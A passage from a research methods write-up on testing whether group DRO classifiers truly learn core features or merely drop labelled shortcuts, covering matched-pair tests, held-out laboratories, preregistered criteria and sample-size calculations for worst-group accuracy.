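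ERM must also rely on the withheld shortcut, because otherwise group DRO has nothing to fix. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, offers a way to check this in advance with little effort. It selects examples in which a cue is present but its usual label is wrong, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent. For example, if a network classifies 30% of primordial follicles as "growing" when they come from one scanner and 5% when they come from the other, it probably uses the scanner as a cue.

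Matched pairs then isolate the cause. Scanning the same slide on both machines gives two images of the same follicle without any editing. A second set of pairs would change the granulosa cells but keep the scanner and the size the same, to test whether the network responds to the feature that defines the class.

The final test images should come from laboratories whose data no mixture of the training groups can reproduce. Group DRO already trains for low loss on such mixtures, so testing on them would show little. New laboratories also differ in ways that nobody has catalogued, so testing on their images may expose shortcuts that the researchers have overlooked. A reference network trained on images from the new laboratories would show how much accuracy is achievable there.

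Developers would choose all settings without seeing the withheld labels or any image from the new laboratories. The gene experiment shows how easily test data can influence the choice of settings. Having a separate team hold the test data would prevent this.

The study needs six training procedures. Four of them combine ERM or group DRO with ordinary or strong regularisation. Comparing ERM and group DRO at the same regularisation strength isolates the effect of the objective, and comparing all four shows whether group DRO's gains depend on strong regularisation. The fifth is balanced sampling, which uses the same group labels but keeps its weights fixed. The sixth is last-layer retraining, which keeps ERM's features. If these two do as well as group DRO, the gains come from the group labels. All six should start from the same pretrained network, and repeating the study from random weights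 would show how much of the result is due to pretraining.

The researchers should also publish in advance which results would count on each side. The following criteria are one possibility.

| Test of the group DRO network | Evidence that it learned the relation | Evidence that it only dropped the labelled shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the labelled shortcut | few changed answers | few changed answers |
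| Change only the withheld shortcut | at most 2 points more changed answers than after an irrelevant change | at least as many changed answers as for ERM |
| Change only the core feature | answers change with the class | answers often stay the same |
| Images from new laboratories | accuracy within 2 points of the reference network | accuracy as far below the reference as ERM's |

Theory for unlimited data predicts the right-hand column if the withheld shortcut predicts the class better than the network can from the cells. Results between the two columns would be inconclusive. Both columns have the same entry in the first row, so existing benchmarks can't settle the question.

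### How many test examples it takes

Suppose the study has to distinguish an accuracy of 85% in the smallest group from one of 90%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that is. If each network has its own test images, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

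where $p_1 = 0.85$, $p_2 = 0.90$ and $\bar p = 0.875$ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. The formula gives about 685 images per network, all from the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, researchers would have to sort through some 68,500 images to find them.

Existing test sets are much too small. The *Reproducibility study* had 165 test images in its rarest CelebA group. With that many images per network, a study would detect a five-point difference only about 28% of the time.

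A paired test, with both networks classifying the same images, can reduce the number considerably. If $d$ is the difference in accuracy and $\psi$ the share of images that exactly one network gets right, the requirement becomes

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.05$, the results are as follows.

| Share of images that exactly one network gets right | Images needed in the smallest group |
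|---|---|
| 5% (the better network makes no errors of its own) | about 155 |
| 10% | about 310 |
| 22% (the two networks' errors are independent) | about 690 |

Even with independent errors, 690 shared images replace two separate sets of 685. Researchers can estimate $\psi$ in a small pilot study before collecting the rest of the images.

Differences between training runs raise the requirement again. Suppose worst-group accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of two points, and the study trains five networks with each procedure. The seeds then add a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.3$ points to the 1.8 points from the images, and the power of the unpaired test could fall from 80% to about 63%. Testing whether group DRO's advantage grows with strong regularisation involves four procedures instead of two, so detecting an effect of the same size takes roughly twice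 as many images for each procedure.

Bounding a flip rate takes fewer examples. If a network changes none of its answers on 300 matched pairs, its true flip rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Obstacles and partial remedies

Most shortcuts are harder than the scanner to change without changing something else. Changing follicle size, for example, requires editing the image, and enlarging it also enlarges the cells and blurs their edges. Edited text has a similar problem. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so a classifier might partly learn the editors' habits. Those habits can't fully explain the gains, because adding the rewritten reviews also raised BERT's accuracy by four to five points on unedited tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews.

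Generated edits can also fail to change the shortcut. When Alavi used an automatic image editor, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. A network that responds to 20% of real background changes would show a flip rate of only 3–9% and look more robust than it is. Edits that damage the core feature make the network look less robust than it is. Checking edits by hand can measure both errors, but a small sample gives a weak guarantee. Finding no bad edits among 50 shows only that the true rate is probably below 5.8%.

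An irrelevant change of the same type, such as replacing one forest with another, gives a fairer baseline than cropping or mirroring the image. When Alavi used simple changes like cropping or mirroring as the baseline, the procedure wrongly identified 10 of 30 irrelevant edits as shortcuts, but it identified none when the baseline was matched irrelevant edits. The experimenters in the chest X-ray study also checked their classifiers with a second, independent image generator, so that a classifier couldn't pass merely by adapting to the quirks of the first.

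Counting changed answers can miss a shortcut. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight shortcuts that all indicated the same label. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it, and a test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test based on changes in the network's score found all eight. The study should therefore record both scores and answers, and change the labelled and withheld shortcuts separately and together.

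Disagreement about the mechanism is harder to remedy. When two crowdworkers rewrote the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. The overlap was low partly because there are many ways to turn praise into criticism, but it also means that no single set of words is the core feature of a review. Tasks with an explicit definition, like the follicles, avoid much of the problem. For diagnoses, researchers could use a later biopsy or laboratory result as the label instead of one doctor's reading of the image, and separately analyse the cases on which experts disagree.

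Rare groups will stay small in any natural sample, but researchers can search for them deliberately when they assemble the test set, because accuracy within a group does not depend on how common the group is. Bender and colleagues' dataset includes only 117 small growing follicles, and some of those have to go into training, so even the paired test would probably need images from several more laboratories. Researchers can also make rare cases from common ones by scanning any slide again on the other scanner, which produces a matched pair. Where testing a shortcut requires editing images, a smaller set of naturally rare images would show whether the edited ones give the same result.
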